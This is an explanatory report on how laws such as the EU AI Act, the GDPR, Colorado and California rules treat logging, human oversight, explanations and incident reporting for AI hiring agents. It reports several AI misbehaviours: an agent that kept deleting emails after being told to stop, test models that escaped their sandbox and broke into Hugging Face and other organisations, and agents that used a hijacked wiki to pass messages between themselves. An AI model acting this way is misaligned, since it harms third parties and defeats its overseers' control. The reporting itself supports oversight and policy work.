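The Act does not list any of these columns for a hiring system. *Article 12* sets a fixed minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified it. Providers of other systems must work out what to record from the purposes of the log.

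| Column | Does Article 12 probably require it for hiring? |
|---|---|
| Time | Yes, because nobody could reconstruct a run without it |
| Instruction | Yes, because a careless instruction can create a risk |
| Tool call | Yes, because the agent affects applicants through its tools |
| Data read | Yes, though a reference to the file should be enough |
| Authority | Uncertain |
| Approval | Uncertain, but the employer needs it to show that anyone was supervising |
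| Outcome | Yes, because monitoring depends on it |

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI share. It proposes also recording changes of authority, oversight checkpoints and who was responsible for the final decision, and applies this proposal to a hypothetical hiring process. This is an ambitious reading of Article 12, because the article requires only biometric systems to log who verified the results.

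The practical case for recording approvals is stronger. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) stresses that logging and human oversight are separate duties, and *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can technically satisfy the logging duty without showing that effective oversight was possible. An entry reading "approved by recruiter" proves only that somebody clicked a button. If the log also recorded that the recruiter had the application open for two seconds, an investigator could tell that the approval involved little or no review.

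Basic logging can take little work to add. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up a logging system for its AI in about 32 person-hours over two working days. The records identified the customer organisation but not the individual user. Adding names would have meant changing how people log in and might have raised privacy concerns.

European standards bodies could settle which fields a log needs, but Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* found only draft standards. It recommends signing each entry with a key that the agent doesn't hold and linking each signature to the one before, so that any later change to an entry can be detected. This is sensible because an agent with access to the employer's files might be able to edit its own log. But the article's author, who is building a tool of this kind, is too confident that the method would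 satisfy the aim of Article 12. The method can't detect events that were never recorded.

### Whether the chain of thought counts

Article 12 does not mention a chain of thought, but some lawyers seem to expect logs to contain more than a list of actions. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts judged whether technical documentation complied with the Act, and a language model summarised their comments. According to the summary, the main weakness under Article 12 was a frequent failure to log the AI's intermediate decision-making steps. The summary is weak evidence of what the law means, but it is reasonable to expect these steps to be logged.

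An employer can log intermediate steps without relying on the chain of thought. The assessment at 09:02:31 could include separate scores, such as 21 out of 25 for experience and 0 out of 25 for education. A recruiter who saw that zero for an applicant with a good foreign degree would know to check the education score. Written reasoning can't replace the record of tool calls, because it may not reflect what produced the score and may describe actions the agent never took. There is a stronger case for using written reasoning under Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output.

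### How long to keep it

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If the employer receives only summaries of the model's reasoning, the full text stays on the developer's servers, and neither article requires the developer to keep it.

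Six months is a short time to keep logs of hiring decisions. An applicant might learn only a year later that the employer rejected everyone with a foreign degree the week they applied, and by then the employer could have deleted the evidence. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. Longer storage increases the harm if somebody steals the logs, so there is good reason to record the application number in each entry instead of copying the CV.

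### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* says that, as appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
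- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. This is one of the few duties in the Act that get stricter as a system becomes more autonomous. Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who needs a manager's permission to reverse a rejection would probably not have enough authority.

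Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. Its closest requirement applies to remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. The hiring agent could therefore comply while sending some rejections by itself, provided that a recruiter could intervene effectively. It is doubtful that a recruiter could. A recruiter can reopen an application after the rejection has gone out, but the applicant may already have accepted another job.

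A stop button also needs more thought for an agent than for a machine. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A reliable stop therefore has to work in the scaffolding, by withdrawing the agent's access to its tools. Whether the agent stops in a "safe state" matters too. If the hiring agent stops after marking 40 people as rejected but before emailing them, someone has to find those 40 and decide what to do.

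### Oversight rules elsewhere

Singapore's voluntary framework is more specific than the EU's rules about when a person should step in. Under the framework, a recruiter would have to approve the hiring agent's rejection emails, because the agent cannot take them back. The framework also lists traceability and auditability as requirements, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). The EU's duty will be binding, but it lets the provider decide where the checkpoints go.

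South Korea's AI Basic Act requires businesses that offer high-impact AI to have people manage and supervise it, and to keep documents on the steps they took to make it safe and reliable. These documents might describe the employer's approval procedure without recording any particular rejection.

China's 2021 ethical norms for AI in general call for people to have the right to stop an AI system at any time and for AI to remain under human control. Neither those norms nor the country's 2026 policy on agents binds companies. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs of network activity and security events for at least six months, but those logs might not show why an agent rejected someone.

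| Place | Records | Human oversight | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months | Overseers able to understand, override and stop the system | Binding for hiring from 2 December 2027 |
| South Korea | Documents on safety and reliability measures | Management and supervision by people | Binding since 22 January 2026 |
| China | Network logs, kept for at least six months | A right to stop AI at any time | Log rule binding; ethical norms not |
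| Singapore | Traceability and auditability | Approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions | Voluntary |
| California | Data from automated hiring systems, kept for four years | No general duty to approve an agent's actions | Binding since 1 October 2025 |

The AI statutes of New York and Japan do not require an employer to log an agent's actions or appoint an overseer. The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, and neither does the United States at the federal level. US federal rules require employers to keep hiring records for a year, but this applies to a log of an agent's actions only if one was created.

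### When several companies' agents share a task

The sample log covers one agent inside one company. Suppose the hiring agent also checks qualifications through other companies:

1. It asks a screening firm's agent to verify an applicant's degree.
2. The screening agent sends the university's name to a third company's agent, which searches a database of institutions.
3. The database spells the name differently, so the search finds nothing.
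4. The screening agent reports the degree as "not verified".
5. The hiring agent rejects the applicant.

All three logs could be accurate and still not explain the rejection. The employer's log contains "not verified", the screening firm's contains "no match", and the database company's contains a search that returned no results, with no applicant's name. An investigator would have to discover that the other two companies were involved, obtain their logs and work out which entries belonged together. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds no shared mechanism for combining evidence across companies.

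*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) compares agent frameworks and monitoring platforms and finds that each describes agents, tools and workflows in its own terms. Agents' work can be hard to follow even inside one system. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said of the helper agents that a coding agent starts, "you can't really perceive that".

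It can also become unclear who authorized what. The employer allowed the screening firm to check a degree, but may not have allowed it to pass the applicant's details to someone else. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) note in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* that the Five Eyes guidance calls for a durable record of what an agent did and under whose authority. Their prototype intercepts both tool calls and messages between agents, checks whether a written policy allows them, and records the rule it applied and the version of the policy in force. This could show whether the firm was allowed to share the applicant's details, at least if the message passed through the prototype. But the prototype does not yet verify credentials cryptographically, and each of the three companies would have to run a compatible system.

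A simpler, partial remedy would be for agents to attach a tracking number to each request and pass it on to every service that handles the request, as ordinary web software often does. The three logs would then share a case number. The employer would still need contracts requiring its suppliers to keep their logs as long as it keeps its own and to hand them over after a complaint. The employer's stop button would also need to cancel requests already sent, or the screening firm might go on processing an applicant after the employer had halted the run.

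### How well people supervise

All of this assumes that people who can intervene will do so, which research on hiring gives reason to doubt. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022), 181 recruiters assessed CVs with the help of AI of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI assessed them less accurately than those with the worse AI, apparently because they put in less effort. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025), 528 people chose between candidates after seeing recommendations from a simulated AI. When the AI was severely biased by race, participants followed its preferences in up to about 90% of cases. A recruiter who reviews the hiring agent's rejections could therefore approve its bias.

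Most of the data on agents comes from programmers, who see a permission prompt when a coding agent tries to run a command or change a file. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe their own habits generously, so they probably review requests less carefully than these figures suggest.

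Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals switched off. That approval rate proves little by itself because most requests are harmless, so Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

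Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with that automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Even with these two caveats, 13.6% is a very low rate for a safeguard.

Participants did better in Yan's preregistered experiment, in which 113 people with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. They had only 18 decisions to make, and each prompt described the action in plain language, which may explain much of the difference. Coding agents often show only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the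 user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do to the files.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more. They may be supervising differently, by watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This approach works less well in hiring, where the harm is done once an email goes out, than in programming, where a change can be undone.

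### Approving everything or only what matters

Many people who use agents think that having to approve every step removes the benefit of using them. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a company could comply with Article 14 on paper by having a person check everything its agent does, yet lose the protection that the article is meant to provide. But if the procedure leads reviewers to approve actions without properly checking them, it may not comply even on paper, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and specifically mentions automation bias.

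The usual reply is to require approval only for actions that can't be undone. Some evidence supports this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous, but they are evidently reading the plans.

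Yan's experiment suggests that reducing the number of prompts is not enough to prevent mistaken approvals. In one version, an automated reviewer handled the routine actions, which cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10. Participants still saw all seven actions that went beyond the task, including the permanent deletion of an old timesheet. The deletion was approved by 36.4% of this group, compared with 35.3% of those who were prompted for every action. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts over a long day. It does show that people can approve an irreversible action even when they are not tired.

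Hiring poses a further problem for the reply, because rejecting applicants, the irreversible act, is a large part of the agent's job. Suppose the agent takes five actions on each of 10,000 applications and rejects 8,000 people. Approving every action would mean 50,000 prompts, or about 139 hours of clicking at ten seconds each. Approving only the rejections would mean 8,000 decisions, but a proper review of each might take five minutes, or about 667 hours in total. That is roughly four months of full-time work for one recruiter, and much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

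The employer could reduce this work by making rejections reversible. If the software held each email for two days, a recruiter could correct a mistake before the applicant heard anything. Recruiters could also approve the screening criteria before each run, then review borderline cases and a random sample of the rest. If the agent had wrongly discounted a foreign degree in one in ten rejections, a random sample of 20 would include at least one such mistake about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20). The recruiter would still have to notice the mistake, so the employer should show them the full application before the agent's score.

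Approval requirements for agents tend to loosen over time. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that introduced agents to support human decisions and then gradually relaxed the approval requirements, until nobody could reconstruct who had authorised an action. An employer could guard against this by recording every change to the approval rules, and who made it, in the same log as the agent's actions.

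## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

A recruiter would see in the log that the hiring agent gave an applicant 41 points when the cut-off was 50. The applicant never sees the log, and wouldn't learn much from it without knowing what the points were for. Several laws entitle the applicant to an *explanation*, which is an account of how a system used a person's data to reach a particular decision that is clear enough for that person to challenge the decision.

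Applicants learn from a notice only that an AI is involved. A log is for the employer and regulators, and a chain of thought may not contain the real reason for a rejection.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the example of online recruitment without any human intervention. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) read this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

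A company may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

It is therefore doubtful that the hiring agent may send rejections by itself in the EU, even if it explains them. Consent is a weak legal basis, because applicants who want the job can hardly refuse. The EU's data protection authorities accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automation to draw up a shortlist, but an employer with 300 would struggle to show that it does.

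Article 15 lets people ask a company for the data it holds about them, and the company normally has a month to reply. If it made an automated decision covered by Article 22, its reply must also include "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether that phrase meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

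The CJEU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain personal details "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the company should disclose its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The company argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose anything more.

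The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated process works and the result it produced. The company must:

- describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used;
- do so concisely and intelligibly, which rules out merely sending an algorithm or describing every step;
- provide the explanation however complex the system is;
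- give any information that it considers a trade secret, or that includes other people's data, to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

The words "actually applied" matter for AI agents because a language model can easily produce a plausible reason for any decision. In CK's case, the company had to explain how it reached the result that led to the refusal, even though it had sent her a different result. But the judgment does not give people everything they need to check an explanation themselves. If the hiring employer sent a false explanation, the applicant might need a regulator to obtain the records.

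The employer must explain a rejection even if another company made the model. The duty falls on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For the hiring agent, that is the employer.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation from deployers of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including hiring systems. Under *Article 86* (European Commission), the person affected may obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 sets no deadline for a reply and gives no right to human review.

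Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR may therefore limit its practical impact. That criticism is fair for fully automated rejections, but Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help applicants whom a manager rejected on an AI's advice.

The consumer organisation BEUC wants explanations to help people complain as well as understand. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it asks for guidelines applying the Dun & Bradstreet judgment's reading of "meaningful" to Article 86. An explanation should then reveal possible breaches, such as a lack of human oversight, that a person could report to the authorities. The shared wording and purpose support this reading, although the court has yet to rule on Article 86. BEUC also wants deployers to send explanations without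 being asked. That would help people who don't know their rights, but a right "to obtain" an explanation suggests they have to ask.

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act left Article 86 unchanged but complicated its starting date. A manual from Austria's social ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gives the date as 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI* postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not the chapter containing Article 86. An applicant would still have difficulty using the Article 86 right before 2 December 2027, because it depends on that classification. The grace period for older systems could also keep the right from applying to some hiring agents for longer.

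A separate European Commission proposal would amend the GDPR to let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft of the Council's first compromise text did not include the change to Article 22. Neither the proposal nor the compromise text changes the law unless the EU adopts it.

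### Colorado, Britain, South Korea and China

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, and Ogletree Deakins confirms that these include hiring decisions.

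The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* gives employers 30 days after a rejection to send the applicant a plain-language description of the tool's role, even if the applicant doesn't ask for it. The description must also cover the decision and explain how to request more information, Holland & Knight (2026) reports. Applicants may correct inaccurate data and request a review by someone with authority to change the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The state attorney general's detailed rules are due by 1 January, so employers may have little time to prepare for them.

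The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 in February 2026. Companies may now make significant automated decisions more freely, though tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment does not bind UK courts, but they may take it into account.

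Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, people affected by AI should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. Businesses that offer high-impact AI must plan how to provide these explanations. The country's data protection law gives people a firmer right to an explanation of fully automated decisions and, in some cases, a right to refuse such decisions.

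Under China's Personal Information Protection Law, people can demand an explanation when an automated decision has a major effect on their rights and interests. They can also refuse a decision made only by automated means. The law does not specify how detailed the explanation must be.

| Law | What triggers the right | What the company must explain | Can the person demand a human review? |
|---|---|---|---|
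| EU GDPR | Solely automated decision with a significant effect | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions |
| EU AI Act | Decision based on a listed high-risk system's output | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Adverse decision that a tool materially influenced | The decision and the tool's role | Yes, if commercially reasonable |
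| UK data law | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision and, on request, the logic | Yes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Being affected by AI; firmer duties for high-impact AI | Main criteria, as far as possible | No individual right |
| China's personal information law | Automated decision with a major effect | Not specified in detail | No express right, but the person can refuse a solely automated decision |

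From January 2027, California's privacy rules will let people ask how certain automated tools reached decisions about them. The laws of Japan, Singapore and New York give people no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. US federal law doesn't either, but it requires reasons in some fields, such as credit.

### Why the chain of thought could mislead

Suppose the rejected payroll applicant's 41 points consist of 21 for experience, 0 for education, 12 for payroll skills and 8 for languages, each out of 25.

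The agent's chain of thought might contain the sentence "Most of the experience is in small firms, so this is not a strong match." If the employer pasted that into a letter, the applicant might spend two years at a larger firm before applying again. But even full marks for experience would have raised the total to only 45. The zero for education lowered the total far more, and the sentence does not mention it. Experiments on faithfulness have found that a model's chain of thought often leaves out factors that influenced its answer.

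The full text could also mislead the applicant. The agent might write that a gap in the CV could be due to illness and then disregard it, but the applicant would understandably take that remark as the reason for the decision. It might include details about other applicants. The CJEU held that a detailed description of every step is not concise enough, so sending pages of reasoning could fail the legal test even if every word were accurate.

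### Explaining by counterfactual

A *counterfactual explanation* tells someone what change would have altered the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the method for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In simplified form, it looks for the altered application *x′* that

minimises d(*x*, *x′*), subject to f(*x′*) = interview

where *x* is the original application, *f* is the agent's decision and *d* measures how much the application has changed. The employer can do this by submitting altered applications, without access to the model's internal workings.

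The CJEU suggested that a similar explanation might be enough in CK's case, but it did not require that kind of explanation. The person must still be able to understand which data the company used.

For the payroll applicant, three tests might give these results:

| Change to the application | New total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks for experience | 45 | Rejection |
| Certificate in the employer's payroll software | 51 | Interview |
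| Equivalent degree from a domestic university | 59 | Interview |

The statements in the second and third rows are both true, which exposes a weakness of the method. An employer could mention only the certificate, which would give the applicant useful advice but hide the fact that its agent gives no credit for a foreign degree. Employers should therefore test for likely sources of discrimination and disclose what they find, even when another answer would make them look better.

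Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so the employer might run each version of the application 20 times, using the same model and instructions as the original decision. If the agent rejected the original application 19 times and invited the applicant 18 times when the degree was domestic, the degree would be a well-supported explanation. If it rejected the original only 11 times, an honest employer would have to say in the letter that chance played a large part.

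### A letter to the applicant

If the tests supported the explanation about the degree, the employer could write:

> Our AI system rejected your application for the payroll job. No member of staff reviewed it first. The system used your CV and degree certificate. It gave you 21 points for experience, 0 for education, 12 for payroll skills and 8 for languages. You needed 50 points for an interview and received 41. You fell short because of your education score. When we tested your application with an equivalent degree from a domestic university, the total rose to 59. Full marks for experience would not have brought it to 50. You can correct any of your details, comment on the decision or contest it. If you reply to this letter, Anna Keller will review your whole application and can reverse the decision. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

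The letter reports what happened in a test and doesn't guess why the model undervalues foreign degrees. The employer's lawyers might not want to send it, because it could be evidence of unlawful discrimination. But an employer that discovers this problem should reverse the rejection and check the other applicants with foreign degrees, not just explain what went wrong.

Reviewing rejections on request would also take fairly little time. If the agent rejected 8,000 people and 5% of them asked for a review, a recruiter who spent five minutes on each request would need about 33 hours. An employer in Colorado would find it hard to argue that this is commercially unreasonable.

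### When a manager signs

Suppose an agent ranks 300 applicants and recommends 20 for interview, and a manager signs the list. The manager might read those 20 applications carefully but never open the other 280. Although a human then chooses among the 20, the agent has effectively rejected everyone else.

The SCHUFA judgment suggests that the GDPR may still protect those 280 people. The CJEU held that a credit score was itself an automated decision when a bank drew "strongly" on it. In that case, a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan almost every time.

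The employer could argue that its situation is different because it both runs the agent and makes the final decision. The court was partly concerned that people would lose protection when two companies split these roles, because the bank that refused the loan did not know how the credit agency had calculated the score. But the court also defined "decision" broadly enough to include a score that plays a determining role, and that reasoning fits a shortlist that a manager signs without checking. If the manager read all 300 applications and often changed the ranking, the GDPR right would probably not apply.

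Article 86 would be a better fit once applicants can use it, because it covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of an AI's output. The preamble, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171*, is slightly narrower because it refers to decisions based "mainly" on that output. A manager's decision to adopt the agent's shortlist would meet even that test.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes software that organises information for human review, unless it produces a ranking or recommendation that materially influences the decision. ZwillGen notes that the law has no general exemption for decisions a human reviews, though a company might fall outside it if someone examined every output alongside the application and exercised independent judgment. California's rules, by contrast, exclude tools whose outputs receive meaningful human review.

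In Britain, the right depends on whether the manager's involvement was meaningful. A signature alone is unlikely to count, and the law requires companies to consider how far profiling determined the result. In South Korea, the right concerning fully automated decisions would be harder to use if a manager took part, but the AI Basic Act's broader promise of an explanation would still apply. In China, the person could lose the right to refuse the decision because of the manager's role, but might keep the right to an explanation.

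## Reporting incidents

*Incident reporting* rules are meant to get information about problems that go beyond a single decision to an authority that can investigate, order a fix or warn others. An explanation of one rejection wouldn't show an applicant that the hiring agent had turned down everyone with a foreign degree that week, or that the developer's model might be doing the same at other companies.

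The rules differ on how serious an event must be to require reporting. Most require actual harm and give little guidance on a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, or on a loss of control that does no measurable damage. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. There were no reports of injuries, and lawyers still disagree about whether the companies had a legal duty to report the break-ins.

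### What counts as an incident

California's SB 53 recognises four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

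Only the last of these can cover a near miss. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same definition. The original bill also covered a critical failure of a model's controls, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Amending the bill therefore removed much of its coverage of near misses.

The EU AI Act sets a lower bar for harm. Under the definition that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to:

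- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An incident is reportable if it causes even one death, or if a hiring system unlawfully discriminates. Near misses are not reportable, nor is a loss of control that causes none of the harms in the Act's definition. According to DLA Piper, the Act leaves many of the terms in that definition vague or undefined.

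The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, to the four harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. A developer that hasn't signed the code could therefore argue that a break-in is not a serious incident unless it caused one of those harms. Under the code, near misses can be a reason for a developer to reassess its models' risks, but the code sets no deadline for reporting them.

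### Who reports, to whom and how fast

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 24 hours, to an authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developer | The state office that administers the act | 72 hours |
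| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Developer that signed the code | AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |

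The code turns Article 55's "without undue delay" into fixed periods. The two-day limit applies even if the developer only reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption (ALLAI, 2025). After the first report, the developer must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The reports must cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. Developers must also look for incidents in outside sources such as news reports, and give users a clear way to report problems.

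On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. If it were, a company's lawyers might advise saying as little as possible.

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, so in practice it will not apply to hiring until the high-risk rules do, on 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 73* lets a provider send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. An employer that discovers a fault in its hiring agent should therefore cut off the agent's access to email at once, but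 save a copy of the agent's instructions before rewriting them. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. Since the 2026 amendment, providers whose systems are under the AI Office's exclusive authority report directly to it, according to Abreu Advogados.

### Other countries and the US-China channel

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Separate Chinese cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a significant incident and most other network operators four hours. These are the shortest deadlines in any of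 the regimes, but the rules cover network security, so they might not apply to a model that escaped its developer's control without disrupting a network.

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers whose systems exceed its computation threshold to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, but it sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents. Japan, the United Kingdom, Singapore and US federal law impose no general duty to report AI incidents, though other laws, such as those on personal data breaches, may apply.

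In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel does not itself require companies to report anything. US officials could use it to warn China about an escaped model only if the developer had told them, which no federal statute specifically requires.

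### The breaches of summer 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

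After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations in six of those runs. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That description fits how the incidents began better than how one of them ended, because Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real.

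| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices models under test reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises another alert, but staff let the evaluation continue |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the break-in to its own models |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies all three of its incidents, the earliest from April |
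| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the affected organisations, though it cannot reach one of them |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses the incidents publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

The dates for OpenAI come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the European Commission before they told the public. The officials did not say how long before.

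A week after its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and into a few more accounts during other evaluations. This is a good reason for rules to require a quick first report followed by updates, since a company that waited until it knew everything would not have reported until late August.

US states used their general investigative powers. Fifteen told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena, The Next Web reported.

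### A loss of control without measurable harm

Another case is harder to classify under the definitions. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to each other, making about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, calling it a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents had acted against their developer's intentions.

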